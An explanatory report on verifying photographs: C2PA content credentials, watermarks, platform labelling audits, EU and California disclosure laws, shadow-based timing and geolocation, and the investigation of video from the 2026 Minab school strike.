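Suppose a press photographer uses a camera that signs its pictures to photograph an undamaged bridge pier on the morning after an earthquake. At the newspaper, an editor crops out a bystander. If the crop removes the fourth pixel of the toy picture, the hash changes from 14 to 19 and the camera's signature no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard records the crop, links to the original and signs the new version. Other software leaves either a record that doesn't match the picture or no record. If the editor crops the picture in such software and later opens it in a program that supports the standard, that program's signer implicitly vouches for the crop, according to C2PA. The reader then relies on the newspaper for the crop, which no software recorded.

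On publication, the newspaper's website makes copies for different screen sizes, and each copy needs its own signed record. Many servers also strip these records unless someone configures them not to. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, recommends that publishers remove all earlier records themselves and attach a new one with only the information they are willing to stand behind, a method it calls "clean slate stamping". It recommends this for safety, because the camera's record may contain the exact time and place, and few tools can yet remove such details selectively.

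This protects the photographer, but the reader receives the publisher's signed statement about the picture instead of the camera's signature. The publisher signs that statement with a second certificate, because the current rules allow only approved software or hardware to sign the credential itself. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose. It checks that they publish journalism, but not whether their reports are true. A newspaper that uses this method should store the camera's original file in case anyone disputes the picture.

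The photograph then goes onto a social network. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, and clicking it shows the signer and the software used. But IPTC notes that LinkedIn strips the record from the copy it displays, so a reader who saves the picture can't check it independently. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that other networks have also stripped the record, which leaves viewers with only what the platform chooses to show, if anything.

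Next, a reader takes a screenshot, which creates a new file with similar pixels but no record. A month later somebody posts the screenshot and captions it as a different bridge, and nothing attached to the file contradicts the caption. The newspaper can prepare for this by including its own caption, the date and the location in the record it signs. Anyone who can trace the screenshot back to that record can compare the two captions.

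### Watermarks and fingerprints

There are two ways to get from a picture back to its record. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the pixels containing an identifier that leads to a copy of the record in an online database. Software can also calculate a fingerprint from the picture's general appearance, without adding anything to the picture, and store it with the record. It can later find the record by searching for similar fingerprints.

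A toy fingerprint can give each pixel a 1 if it is brighter than the picture's average and a 0 otherwise. The values 12, 200, 45 and 7 have an average of 66, so their fingerprint is 0100. If a platform compresses the picture and the values become 14, 196, 47 and 9, the hash changes from 14 to 22 but the fingerprint is still 0100. However, different pictures can have the same fingerprint, because every four-pixel picture in which only the second pixel is brighter than average produces 0100.

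Real fingerprints are much longer, but they still have to tolerate small differences, so mistakes are likely in a large database. If software wrongly matches one pair of pictures in a million, a search through 100 million records will return about 100 wrong matches. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any record found through a fingerprint. That review could be difficult for a picture of a bridge that many people photograph from the same spot.

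Watermarks fail in other ways. GDN Online reported that in July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 pictures from Meta's own image generator. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal, according to a survey of detectors by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). The EBU also saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a picture made with Google's AI.

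People can remove watermarks on purpose. Adobe has published the design of its TrustMark watermark, so anyone can use it, but a forger can also study the design to learn how to remove the mark. IPTC considers TrustMark useful only against accidental loss. Companies keep other designs secret to make removal harder, but outsiders then depend on each company's detector. Someone can also copy a watermark from a genuine photograph onto a fake, so that the fake leads to the genuine photograph's record. IPTC advises storing a small copy of the original picture with the record, so that viewers can check whether it matches the picture they are looking at.

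Looking up a record can also expose the person who does it. If a service needs the full image, a reporter checking a leaked photograph has to upload it. The standard allows software to read the watermark on the reporter's computer and send only the identifier, which is safer, but services don't have to offer this.

### The conformance programme and who uses the standard

Until recently, the C2PA kept an unofficial list of trusted signers. It launched a formal conformance programme on 4 June 2025. Companies sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their product follows the standard and meets its security requirements. The programme covers products that create credentials, products that check them, and the authorities that issue certificates. A signer's certificate states the product's security level so a viewer can take it into account.

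By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Approval reduces the risk of careless implementation but does not remove it, as Buchanan's forgeries with valid Pixel credentials showed.

Companies have adopted the standard faster for creating credentials than for displaying them. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to the pictures their AI systems generate, and France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast as a single video file. Nobody yet signs live broadcasts in regular production, although the standard now covers them. As of July 2026, according to IPTC, most people would not see a credential unless they installed a browser extension or used one of the few sites that display credentials.

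Messaging apps may change this, because many people receive doubtful pictures through them. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, describes a Google Messages feature that became available around the start of September. On an Android phone, the user holds a finger on the picture, taps "Info" and looks for a section called "How this was made". It can show that a camera captured the picture and that someone later edited it with AI. When the record leaves the kind of editing unclear, the app shows that the picture may have been edited with AI tools. The feature doesn't work in the web version, and few users are likely to find it unless they already doubt the picture.

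TikTok joined the C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. In its announcement, C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That figure combines credentials, watermarks and labels that users added themselves, so it doesn't show how many items would have gone unlabelled without the C2PA record. It also doesn't show how many AI videos TikTok missed.

### Tests of the platforms

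Independent tests give a better idea of what platforms miss. In October 2025 The Washington Post generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a Content Credential, and posted it on eight platforms with their default settings. All eight stripped the record, even in this simple case. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, but the notice was in a description that viewers had to open, and it did not mention AI. The test used only one video, so it can't show how often platforms fail.

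The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported on a test in which it published 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) reports the share that each platform labelled. IPTC identified several of the reasons for these results.

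| Platform | AI items labelled | A gap that IPTC identified |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Missed Meta's output |
| Pinterest | 67% | Missed Google's output |
| YouTube | About 50% | Missed Meta's output |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's output |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Apparently did not read C2PA records |

The gaps came largely from incompatible formats. Meta marked its pictures with an older label, a standard IPTC field, which LinkedIn did not read. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA records but followed different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that AI companies attach both the IPTC field and a C2PA record. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October, so engineers can fix part of the problem fairly quickly.

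The audits were also an easy test, because Indicator used well-known generators and did not try to hide anything, whereas a forger would remove the marks first. Indicator tested only AI content, so the audits do not show what happens to genuine photographs from signing cameras. A high labelling rate is also not evidence that viewers can inspect where a picture came from, because a platform can read a record during upload, add a label and still delete the record.

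In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined the detectors that AI companies must now offer. Indicator reported that seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the rest, only one company's tool recognised every picture from its own generator. Someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try several of these tools, and even if all of them return a negative result, the picture may have come from another generator or lost its watermark.

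### How labels change what viewers believe

Even where platforms show labels, the labels have a moderate effect on viewers. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested AI labels on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures generated or altered with AI. One of the AI pictures showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-generated" on three of the six AI pictures, and a third saw "Misleading" on three. After each post, participants judged whether the pictured event had really happened.

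Both labels lowered belief in the labeled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The wording made no measurable difference. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any such label as a general warning and pay little attention to what it says.

Labels also raised belief in pictures without them. Participants who saw some labels rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher than the control group did, about a fifth of the direct effect. Viewers may assume that the platform would have labelled a picture if AI had made it. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, though the second figure was too small to distinguish from zero. The study was not large enough to establish whether the increase was really larger for real photographs.

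A rough calculation shows why it matters how many AI pictures a platform labels. If it labels a share *s* of them, the average change in belief in its AI pictures is about

−0.091 × *s* + 0.019 × (1 − *s*)

This is zero when *s* is about 17%, or about 11% if the effect on unlabelled AI pictures is 0.011. Instagram's rate in Indicator's audit, 14%, lies between the two. At that rate, labelling would do almost nothing to reduce belief in AI pictures overall, because people would trust the few labelled ones less but the many unlabelled ones slightly more. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since participants saw a label on a quarter of their posts, and people who rarely see labels probably conclude less from a missing one. At LinkedIn's 67%, the labels would clearly help.

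The participants were also younger than most populations, with an average age of 31, and mostly well educated. An American experiment that Pawelczyk and colleagues cite found that the label "AI-generated" had about half the effect, so the figures could easily differ elsewhere.

Labels that show where a news picture came from have the opposite purpose, to support trust. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed participants six news article previews, with or without such a label. IPTC reports a sample of about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. The labels made the pictures seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. This is encouraging for honest publishers, but a credential obtained by a forger would presumably increase trust too, so the finding is also a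 reason to be strict about who can sign.

### Marking AI output and certifying camera output

The same kind of record can mark a picture as AI-generated or certify that it came from a camera, but a forger has to remove an AI mark and fake a camera record. A screenshot removes the attached AI record, and some generators never add one. Faking a camera record requires exploiting a flaw, getting hold of a key or photographing a fake scene. Honest photographers have good reason to keep the camera's record, while honest users of AI tools have little reason to remove the mark. AI marks are therefore most useful for preventing accidental confusion, such as when people share an advertisement or a joke as news, and less useful against deliberate forgery.

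Photographing an AI-generated image on a screen can defeat both watermarking and signed capture records at once. The new photograph may lose the AI watermark, as in the EBU's example, and a signing camera will add a genuine record of capture.

AI marks can also help someone discredit a true picture. Google embeds its watermark in pictures that its AI has altered as well as those it has generated. A person who dislikes a real photograph could ask the software for a trivial change, post the result and point out that a detector finds the watermark. The detector would be right that AI was used on the file, but the result would mislead viewers about whether the event happened. The photographer's best answer is the original file with its camera record, which is another reason to keep it.

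A society that wanted to preserve direct observation would need camera records more than AI marks. A reliable camera record is positive evidence that a sensor captured something, while a missing AI mark is very weak evidence that content is real, because so many fakes lack one. But most of the law so far concerns AI marks.

### Legal duties in the European Union and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, deepfakes and AI-generated or manipulated text published on matters of public interest need a clear label. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The duty to make AI output detectable had a transition period until 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know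 how many companies have complied. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, accept the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part that commits them to provide a detector. The code recommends using watermarks alongside attached records, so that one may survive if the other is lost.

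California's AI Transparency Act will cover more of the route from camera to viewer. Its duties take effect in stages (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

| Date | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: publishers of deepfakes and of AI text on matters of public interest | Label it clearly |
| 2 August 2026 | California: AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detector |
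| 2 December 2026 | EU: AI providers, at the end of the transition period | Make their output detectable |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large online platforms | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Include provenance data by default in what new devices record |

The platform duty addresses the failure that The Washington Post found. The text in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) covers social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. They must show whether a picture has provenance data and let users inspect the data on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link. They also may not strip data that follow a widely adopted standard, to the extent that compliance is technically feasible. The feasibility limit leaves room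 for argument about compression and resizing, which change a file so that it no longer matches its hash, even when the platform keeps the old record.

The camera duty applies only to models first produced for sale in California from 2028, and older cameras will remain in use for many years. The new cameras must by default record their maker, their model and the time, but only where this is technically feasible and in line with widely adopted standards. The law doesn't list a digital signature among the required contents. Unless makers also sign the data, a user could presumably alter the record much as people can alter the details in an ordinary photo file today.

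California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court treated a platform's failure as one violation a day, the penalty would be about $1.8 million a year, which might be too little to deter a large social network. The penalty would be much larger if the court counted every picture stripped of its provenance data. In August 2026 lawmakers were still considering amendments, including one that would require platforms to preserve this data when users download a picture, so anyone planning for these dates will need to check the current text.

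### Privacy, exclusion and control of the trust list

As laws make records more common, it matters more what they reveal and who controls them. The previous section described the danger to a photographer whose name travels with a picture. C2PA responds that its core standard leaves out the identity of people and organisations, which can be added only through an optional extension. That is accurate, but a time and a place can identify a witness without a name, and tools for removing those details are still rare.

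Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, argues that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. Reinitz proposes that photographers prove their identity to a trusted intermediary, such as a news organisation, which then publicly signs the pictures. That works for photographers whose pictures a newsroom is willing to check, but a witness in a place where the government controls every newsroom still has to choose between staying anonymous and having their pictures verified.

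Critics also fear that credentials will create two classes of pictures, and that pictures from people with old phones or little money will end up in the lower one. C2PA's explainer says that this isn't the intention, and that nobody should judge a picture purely by whether it has a credential. The standard is free to use, and some supporting software is open source. But C2PA's deployment guidance says to "treat content with missing or invalid Content Credentials cautiously", and IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that a picture is untrustworthy. An institution can't follow both the explainer and the deployment guidance, and the explainer's advice is better as long as most honest pictures lack credentials.

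Joining is affordable for a large newspaper. IPTC says a publisher's identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the expense to come from connecting the signing software to the newsroom's systems. A small local paper or a freelance photographer may find these costs too high. They can use an approved camera or editing program instead, but the signature then identifies only the product, so a reader can't tell whose picture it is.

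The trust list gives the C2PA considerable power, because conforming tools treat signers differently if they are not on it. The steering committee includes Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Several of these members sell the cameras, editing software or AI systems that the rules govern. The C2PA replies that any certificate authority that meets its published requirements can join the list, that the working group decides by consensus, and that all C2PA members can take part. It also points to public reviews of the technology by the US standards institute NIST and by intelligence agencies from five countries, though it did not commission any independent reviews.

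Open rules protect against arbitrary exclusion, but they don't give readers or photographers a vote. A company with a seat on the committee may still not apply the standard. In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI website.

Control is already somewhat divided, since IPTC decides which news publishers belong on its list and software that follows the identity extension has to support that list. An institution can also decide for itself whether to trust signers it knows. If a freelance photographer's credential is "valid" but not "trusted", a picture desk can call the photographer on a number it already has, confirm that the certificate is theirs, and then accept their later pictures.

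## Checking a picture that carries no record

Most pictures still reach people without Content Credentials, and often nobody knows who took them. Newsrooms and human rights groups check such pictures against things outside the file, such as maps, the position of the sun and other people's recordings. They usually work in this order:

1. Find the earliest copy. Put the picture, or several frames of a video, into more than one image search engine. A copy older than the claimed event disproves the caption at once. Finding no older copy is weaker evidence, because search engines miss much of what people post.
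2. Identify the person who posted it first, and contact them. Ask for the original file, where they stood, and what else they recorded just before and after. Someone who merely copied the picture will usually struggle to answer.
3. Match the place. Compare buildings, trees, kerbs, signs and hills with satellite images, maps and street-level photographs.
4. Fix the time from shadows and weather. A dry street is suspicious if the nearest weather station measured heavy rain that hour.
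5. Look for a second camera. Another person's recording should show the same event from its own angle.
6. After each step, write down what it established and how confident it leaves you.

The quick steps come first because they settle many cases. An investigator may need only a minute to show that a flood photograph is old, but days to identify an unfamiliar hillside. The second step needs care because a public reply asking "did you film this?" can draw police or soldiers' attention to a witness.

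The file seldom shows when a picture was taken. According to *Shadow Finder*, a guide from Bellingcat, a group that investigates events through public pictures and data, social networks usually remove the date and time stored in a photograph. Photographs are also often posted later than they were taken.

### Working out the time from a shadow

Suppose someone posts a daylight picture of damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. It shows a 2-metre post with a shadow 3.46 metres long on level ground. The post and its shadow are two sides of a right-angled triangle, so the sun's angle above the horizon, *a*, follows from

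tan *a* = 2 / 3.46 = 0.578

which gives 30°. Only the ratio matters, so an investigator can measure both lengths in pixels without knowing the post's real height.

The sun's angle depends on place, date and time:

sin *a* = sin *L* × sin *D* + cos *L* × cos *D* × cos *H*

*L* is the latitude, and *D* is the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead that day. *H* is the angle through which the earth turns between the moment of the picture and local solar noon, at 15° an hour. Lancaster lies at about 54° north. On 20 March *D* is almost zero, so the first term disappears and cos *H* is 0.5/0.587, or 0.852. *H* is then 31.6°, which is 2 hours and 6 minutes. Solar noon in Lancaster that day falls at about 12:19, so the photographer took the picture at about 10:13 or 14:25. We can tell which from the direction of the shadow, because shadows point west of north in the morning and east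 of north in the afternoon.

If the caption says 4 December, it is wrong, because the sun in Lancaster stays below 14° that day and a 2-metre post casts a shadow at least 8 metres long. Ruling out a date this way is often the most useful result. A matching date is weaker evidence, since the sun follows nearly the same path on 20 March and 23 September.

A 5% error in the shadow's length moves the estimate of 10:13 by about 15 minutes. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) reports a test of the method on its author's own photograph from Jerusalem, which gave 09:37 when the camera's clock had recorded 09:43. The method needs a known place and date, level ground and little lens distortion, and the object and its shadow should be roughly at right angles to the camera. The online tool SunCalc does the calculation.

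### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed at least 156 people, 120 of them children, according to an investigation summarised in Democracy Now!'s *The School That Became a Grave* (2026). A video of a crowd outside a partly collapsed building soon circulated. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a journalist describes checking the video.

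The journalist searched for screenshots from the video on Google, Bing and Yandex and found no copy from before 28 February. That result also counts against a later viral post, which said the footage showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. If the footage were of that notorious attack, twelve years earlier, older copies would probably be online. The German broadcaster DW rated the post false.

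A source told the journalist that the school stood on Resalat Boulevard, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which narrowed the search to one street. After about half an hour with Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, the journalist had a likely match for the trees and the building's outline. Then a Telegram post turned up in which someone had already matched the video to a satellite image. Two other researchers reached the same coordinates.

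New Lines Magazine treats these matches as independent, but one was only partly independent because the journalist saw the Telegram post before finishing. To keep a second opinion independent, investigators should write down their own coordinates before looking at anyone else's.

Matching the place also discredited a rival account. Supporters of Iran's former monarchy said that a failed IRGC rocket had hit the school and posted a picture of the supposed launch. It showed snow-capped mountains, which aren't visible from Minab, and another researcher traced it to Zanjan, about 800 miles away. On 2 March the journalist still hadn't determined who had fired on the school, because there were no pictures of the impact or of weapon fragments.

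A week after the strike, an Iranian news agency released seven seconds of video in which a missile hits a building in the same compound. President Donald Trump had just blamed the strike on inaccurate Iranian weapons. The agency had an interest in contradicting him, so the video needed the same checks. Brumfiel (2026), in *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound*, placed the camera in a housing development across the street and matched the sign at the entrance to a clinic. Bellingcat had found the position first, and the Associated Press also located the video, according to The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls’ school*. A weapons expert told Brumfiel that the blurred missile looked consistent with an American Tomahawk and unlike known Iranian designs. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks.

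Satellite images provided another view of the site. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found damage to the clinic and other buildings nearby, and three outside experts confirmed the analysis. Older images showed that the school had been walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, so the attackers may have used outdated information about the site.

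In late March Iran's foreign ministry released two more videos. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used sightlines to work out where they were filmed. If a water tower appears directly in front of a certain building, the camera must be on the line that runs through both. A second pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera is where the lines cross. The first video was probably filmed from an electricity substation about 2.5 kilometres from the base. It shows at least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds, and the fourth hits the area around the school. Another damaged building stood only 100 metres from the school, so Bellingcat did not say which of the two that missile struck.

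The direction of the shadows put the first video between 10:30 and 11:30. Direction is a better clue than length near midday, because in that hour in Minab a 2-metre post's shadow turns by about 23 degrees but shortens by less than 30 centimetres. The shadows in the video from early March put that video between 13:30 and 14:30, so there had been at least two waves of strikes. Footage of the smouldering school matched the earlier period, so the first wave had hit the school.

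Some questions remained open. The ministry had added annotations and pauses to the second video, and it did not answer Bellingcat's request for a longer version of the first. Iranian media had published pictures of Tomahawk fragments, and The New York Times matched a contract number on one of them, but nobody outside Iran could verify where the fragments were found. At the end of March, a log of the case would have listed the place as almost certain, the time as known to within an hour, American responsibility as very probable, and the exact moment of the hit on the school as unresolved. By then, the press had reported that US military investigators considered an American strike likely in a preliminary investigation, which is strong evidence because the military had no motive to blame itself.

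Good checking did not end the dispute. Rigot (2026) recounts in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that Iran's foreign minister had posted a photograph of small, freshly dug graves for the children, and that some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Investigators confirmed that it was authentic. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* that in July Trump dismissed evidence of American responsibility as "AI".

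The photograph of the graves also shows the danger of leaving the first step to a chatbot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok reportedly attributed the picture to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia. Anyone who gets such an answer can check it by asking for the older copy of the picture and opening it.

### What people and models can tell by looking

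Few people who see a picture will draw sightlines. Most just look at it, and recent experiments disagree about how well that works.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) asked visitors to a website to sort pictures of men and women into real and AI-generated. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) ran a similar test with portraits. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) then gave almost the same portraits to AI models that accept images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested both people and models on the kinds of pictures that turn up in small legal disputes, such as photos of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Guessing would get about 50% of answers right in each test.

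| Study | Who judged | Pictures | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 165 people | 120 pictures, fakes from Midjourney | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 adults aged 20 to 69 | 210 portraits, fakes from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% |
| Kim and colleagues | 19 AI models | 198 of the same portraits | 58% to 93% |
| Tan and colleagues | 136 people without forensic training | 200 real pictures and 1,200 fakes from six generators | 65% |
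| Tan and colleagues | 4 AI models | The same pictures | 66% to 79% |

(The figures for models give real and fake pictures equal weight.)

The results differ partly because the researchers chose their fakes differently. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, as a careful forger would. But selection can't fully explain the differences, because Tan and colleagues kept whatever each generator produced first, and people still did no better than chance on the two strongest generators. People recognised 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An average like 65% therefore depends heavily on which generators are tested.

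The subject and the test set-up also affect accuracy. In the two later tests, one model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 87% on the portraits but 66% on the legal evidence. It was given four labelled examples for the portraits and none for the evidence, and the fakes came from different generators, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to faces being easier to judge.

Accuracy also varied between people. On the portraits, it fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties, and people on phones did worse than people on computers. Pavão found that looking for longer helped, whereas Tan and colleagues found that the slowest answers were the least accurate. These results may be compatible, since Pavão's participants took about seven seconds on average, while even the fastest fifth of answers in Tan's study typically took twelve. A few more seconds may help,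 but someone still undecided after two minutes is probably looking at a hard picture.

The August 2026 comparison by Kim and colleagues is the first of these in which AI models clearly outperformed people. None of the 14 models tested in June beat adults in their twenties, who averaged 88.5%. Among five models released in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% and caught all 132 fakes, but it mislabeled 15 of the 66 real photographs as AI-generated.

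The likelihood ratio from the earlier bridge example shows that these two models' answers deserve different weight. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 87% of fakes and 1.5% of real photographs "AI", a ratio of about 58, although the 1.5% reflects a single mistake. For Fable 5 the ratio is only 4.4. If 50 of 1,000 portraits were fake, Fable 5 would flag all 50 along with about 216 real ones, so more than four in five of the portraits it flagged would be real. However, when it labeled a portrait "real", it was never wrong in this test.

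Those ratios may not hold for other material. The portraits came from generators available in July 2025, a year before these models judged them, and changing the labelled examples changed roughly one answer in four across all the models. The four older models that Tan and colleagues tested never rejected a real picture, but they detected on average only 6% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If such a model accepts a photograph of a dented car, an insurer learns almost nothing about whether the photograph is real.

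People can also become too suspicious. Tan and colleagues found that participants rejected 51% of the real receipts and lists. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit group that discusses whether pictures and videos are real. On 285 posts with known answers, the group's combined view was right 72% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "real". The group wrongly called 55 of the 166 real items AI, and such errors became more likely over the year. About 70% of the comments that gave reasons relied on how the item looked or sounded, and only 4% traced where it had come from.

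### What can be learned from the pixels

Specialised detectors, programs trained only to recognise generated images, do well on pictures like those in their training data. Earlier research that Elmas reviews found that these detectors get worse when a new generator appears, and worse still after social networks compress and resize the pictures. A detector's score can help a newsroom decide which pictures to examine first, but it is too weak to settle a disputed case alone.

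Examiners can also test whether a picture came from a particular camera. Small manufacturing differences make some pixels on a sensor slightly more sensitive than others, in a pattern that lasts for the life of the device. An examiner takes many pictures from one camera, filters the scene out of each and combines what remains into a fingerprint. If a disputed picture contains the same pattern, it probably came from that camera. This can support a photographer who still has the phone, but it is little help with an anonymous picture when there is no camera to compare.

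A match is strong but not conclusive evidence, as Geradts (2026) explains in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*. Researchers showed in 2011 that a forger can take the pattern from someone's published photographs and add it to another picture. The copying leaves a clue, because the forgery resembles the photographs the forger used more closely than it should.

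Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, tested a way to detect this clue on 100 simulated forgeries. It caught all of them at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine pictures. A simpler fixed threshold wrongly flagged 13%. Because the sensors were simulated, examiners would have to set their own threshold using pictures from real cameras. The clue is also weaker in newer forgeries made with generative models.

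Better software may improve all these methods, but only up to a limit. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proved that the accuracy of a checker who sees only the image is limited by the statistical difference between real and fake images that remains after a forger has edited the fakes.

Suppose a checker can tell only whether a picture is grainy or smooth, and 80% of real photographs are grainy but only 30% of generated pictures are. Accepting the grainy pictures lets in 80% of the real ones and 30% of the fakes, a gap of 50 percentage points. If a forger adds grain to half of the smooth fakes, 65% of the fakes are grainy and the gap shrinks to 15 points. A forger who can add grain freely will make exactly 80% of the fakes grainy, and then no rule based on grain can tell the two groups apart.

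Real pictures have far more features than this, and the same reasoning applies to all of them together. The theorem doesn't establish how close today's forgers are to closing the gap, so detectors may still be useful now. But training a better detector can't restore a difference that the forger has removed. This limit applies only to evidence within the image, not to physical facts that editing can't change, such as the location of the water tower in Minab.

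### Satellite images

Satellite images are useful for checking other pictures, but they also need checking. A forger can take a real view from Google Earth and have an AI tool add damage. Most people have seen few satellite images and don't know what smoke or rubble looks like from orbit. An analyst quoted in DW's *Fact check* (2026) adds that people assume these images are hard to fake because they are hard to capture.

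In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post got more than 950,000 views. DW found that the "before" image was a genuine Google Earth view from February 2025, with every vehicle in the same position, but showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "after" image was AI-generated, and buildings changed shape between the two. Iran had in fact attacked that base, and authentic satellite images showed damage there.

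Another fake carried the logo of MizarVision, a real Chinese satellite analysis company, and came from an account impersonating it. It showed a refinery in Qatar with several columns of smoke, all at nearly the same stage, because someone had copied one column repeatedly. To check an image like this, an investigator can look for the original view on Google Earth, ask the named company through its own website whether it supplied the picture, and look for another satellite's image of the same place from about the same date.

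That last check depends on companies being willing to release their images. During the war, many commercial providers limited access to detailed images of the region, saying they wanted to prevent their use for targeting. DW reported that fakes were increasingly filling the gap. In July, Planet Labs, a large American provider, reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). The images show damage to almost 800 Iranian military sites.

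The restrictions continued into November, when *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration was pressing companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on 30 November that images of the Middle East war were being held back at Washington's request. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger explains that the companies comply because the US government is their biggest customer.

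American officials and members of Congress fear that Iran uses commercial satellite images to aim at US bases, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). That danger may be real, but restricting the images also hides what American missiles have hit, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular refusal serves. A fixed delay would be easier to defend than an open-ended refusal, because an image of a collapsed school is still evidence months later, long after the position of a parked aircraft is out of date.

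Investigators can prepare by saving images of important places while they are available and by buying from companies in more than one country. In Minab, NPR obtained Planet's images within days of the strike, before the period covered by the 250,000 images that the company later made available again. If missiles had hit the school two weeks later, investigators might have had to wait until July for the same evidence.

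## Tracing an AI summary back to a witness or measurement

By the end of March 2026, investigators of the Minab school strike could show that the United States was very probably responsible, but not exactly when a missile hit the school. Someone who asks a chatbot about the strike may get a single sentence that leaves out both uncertainties. Only a quarter of ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*), so few readers will notice what is missing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a fluent answer gives people the feeling of knowing something without the work of judging it.

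### How honest sources can lead to a wrong summary

Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge after an earthquake and writes, "Hairline crack in pier 3, probably old, no movement measured." A local newspaper reports that engineers found a crack that is probably old. A chatbot shortens this to "engineers found a crack after the earthquake", and a website with AI-written articles turns that into "earthquake cracks bridge". Nobody lied, but the last version contradicts the engineer's notes. Even if each of the three rewrites had a 90% chance of keeping "probably old", the phrase would have only a 73% chance of remaining after all three.

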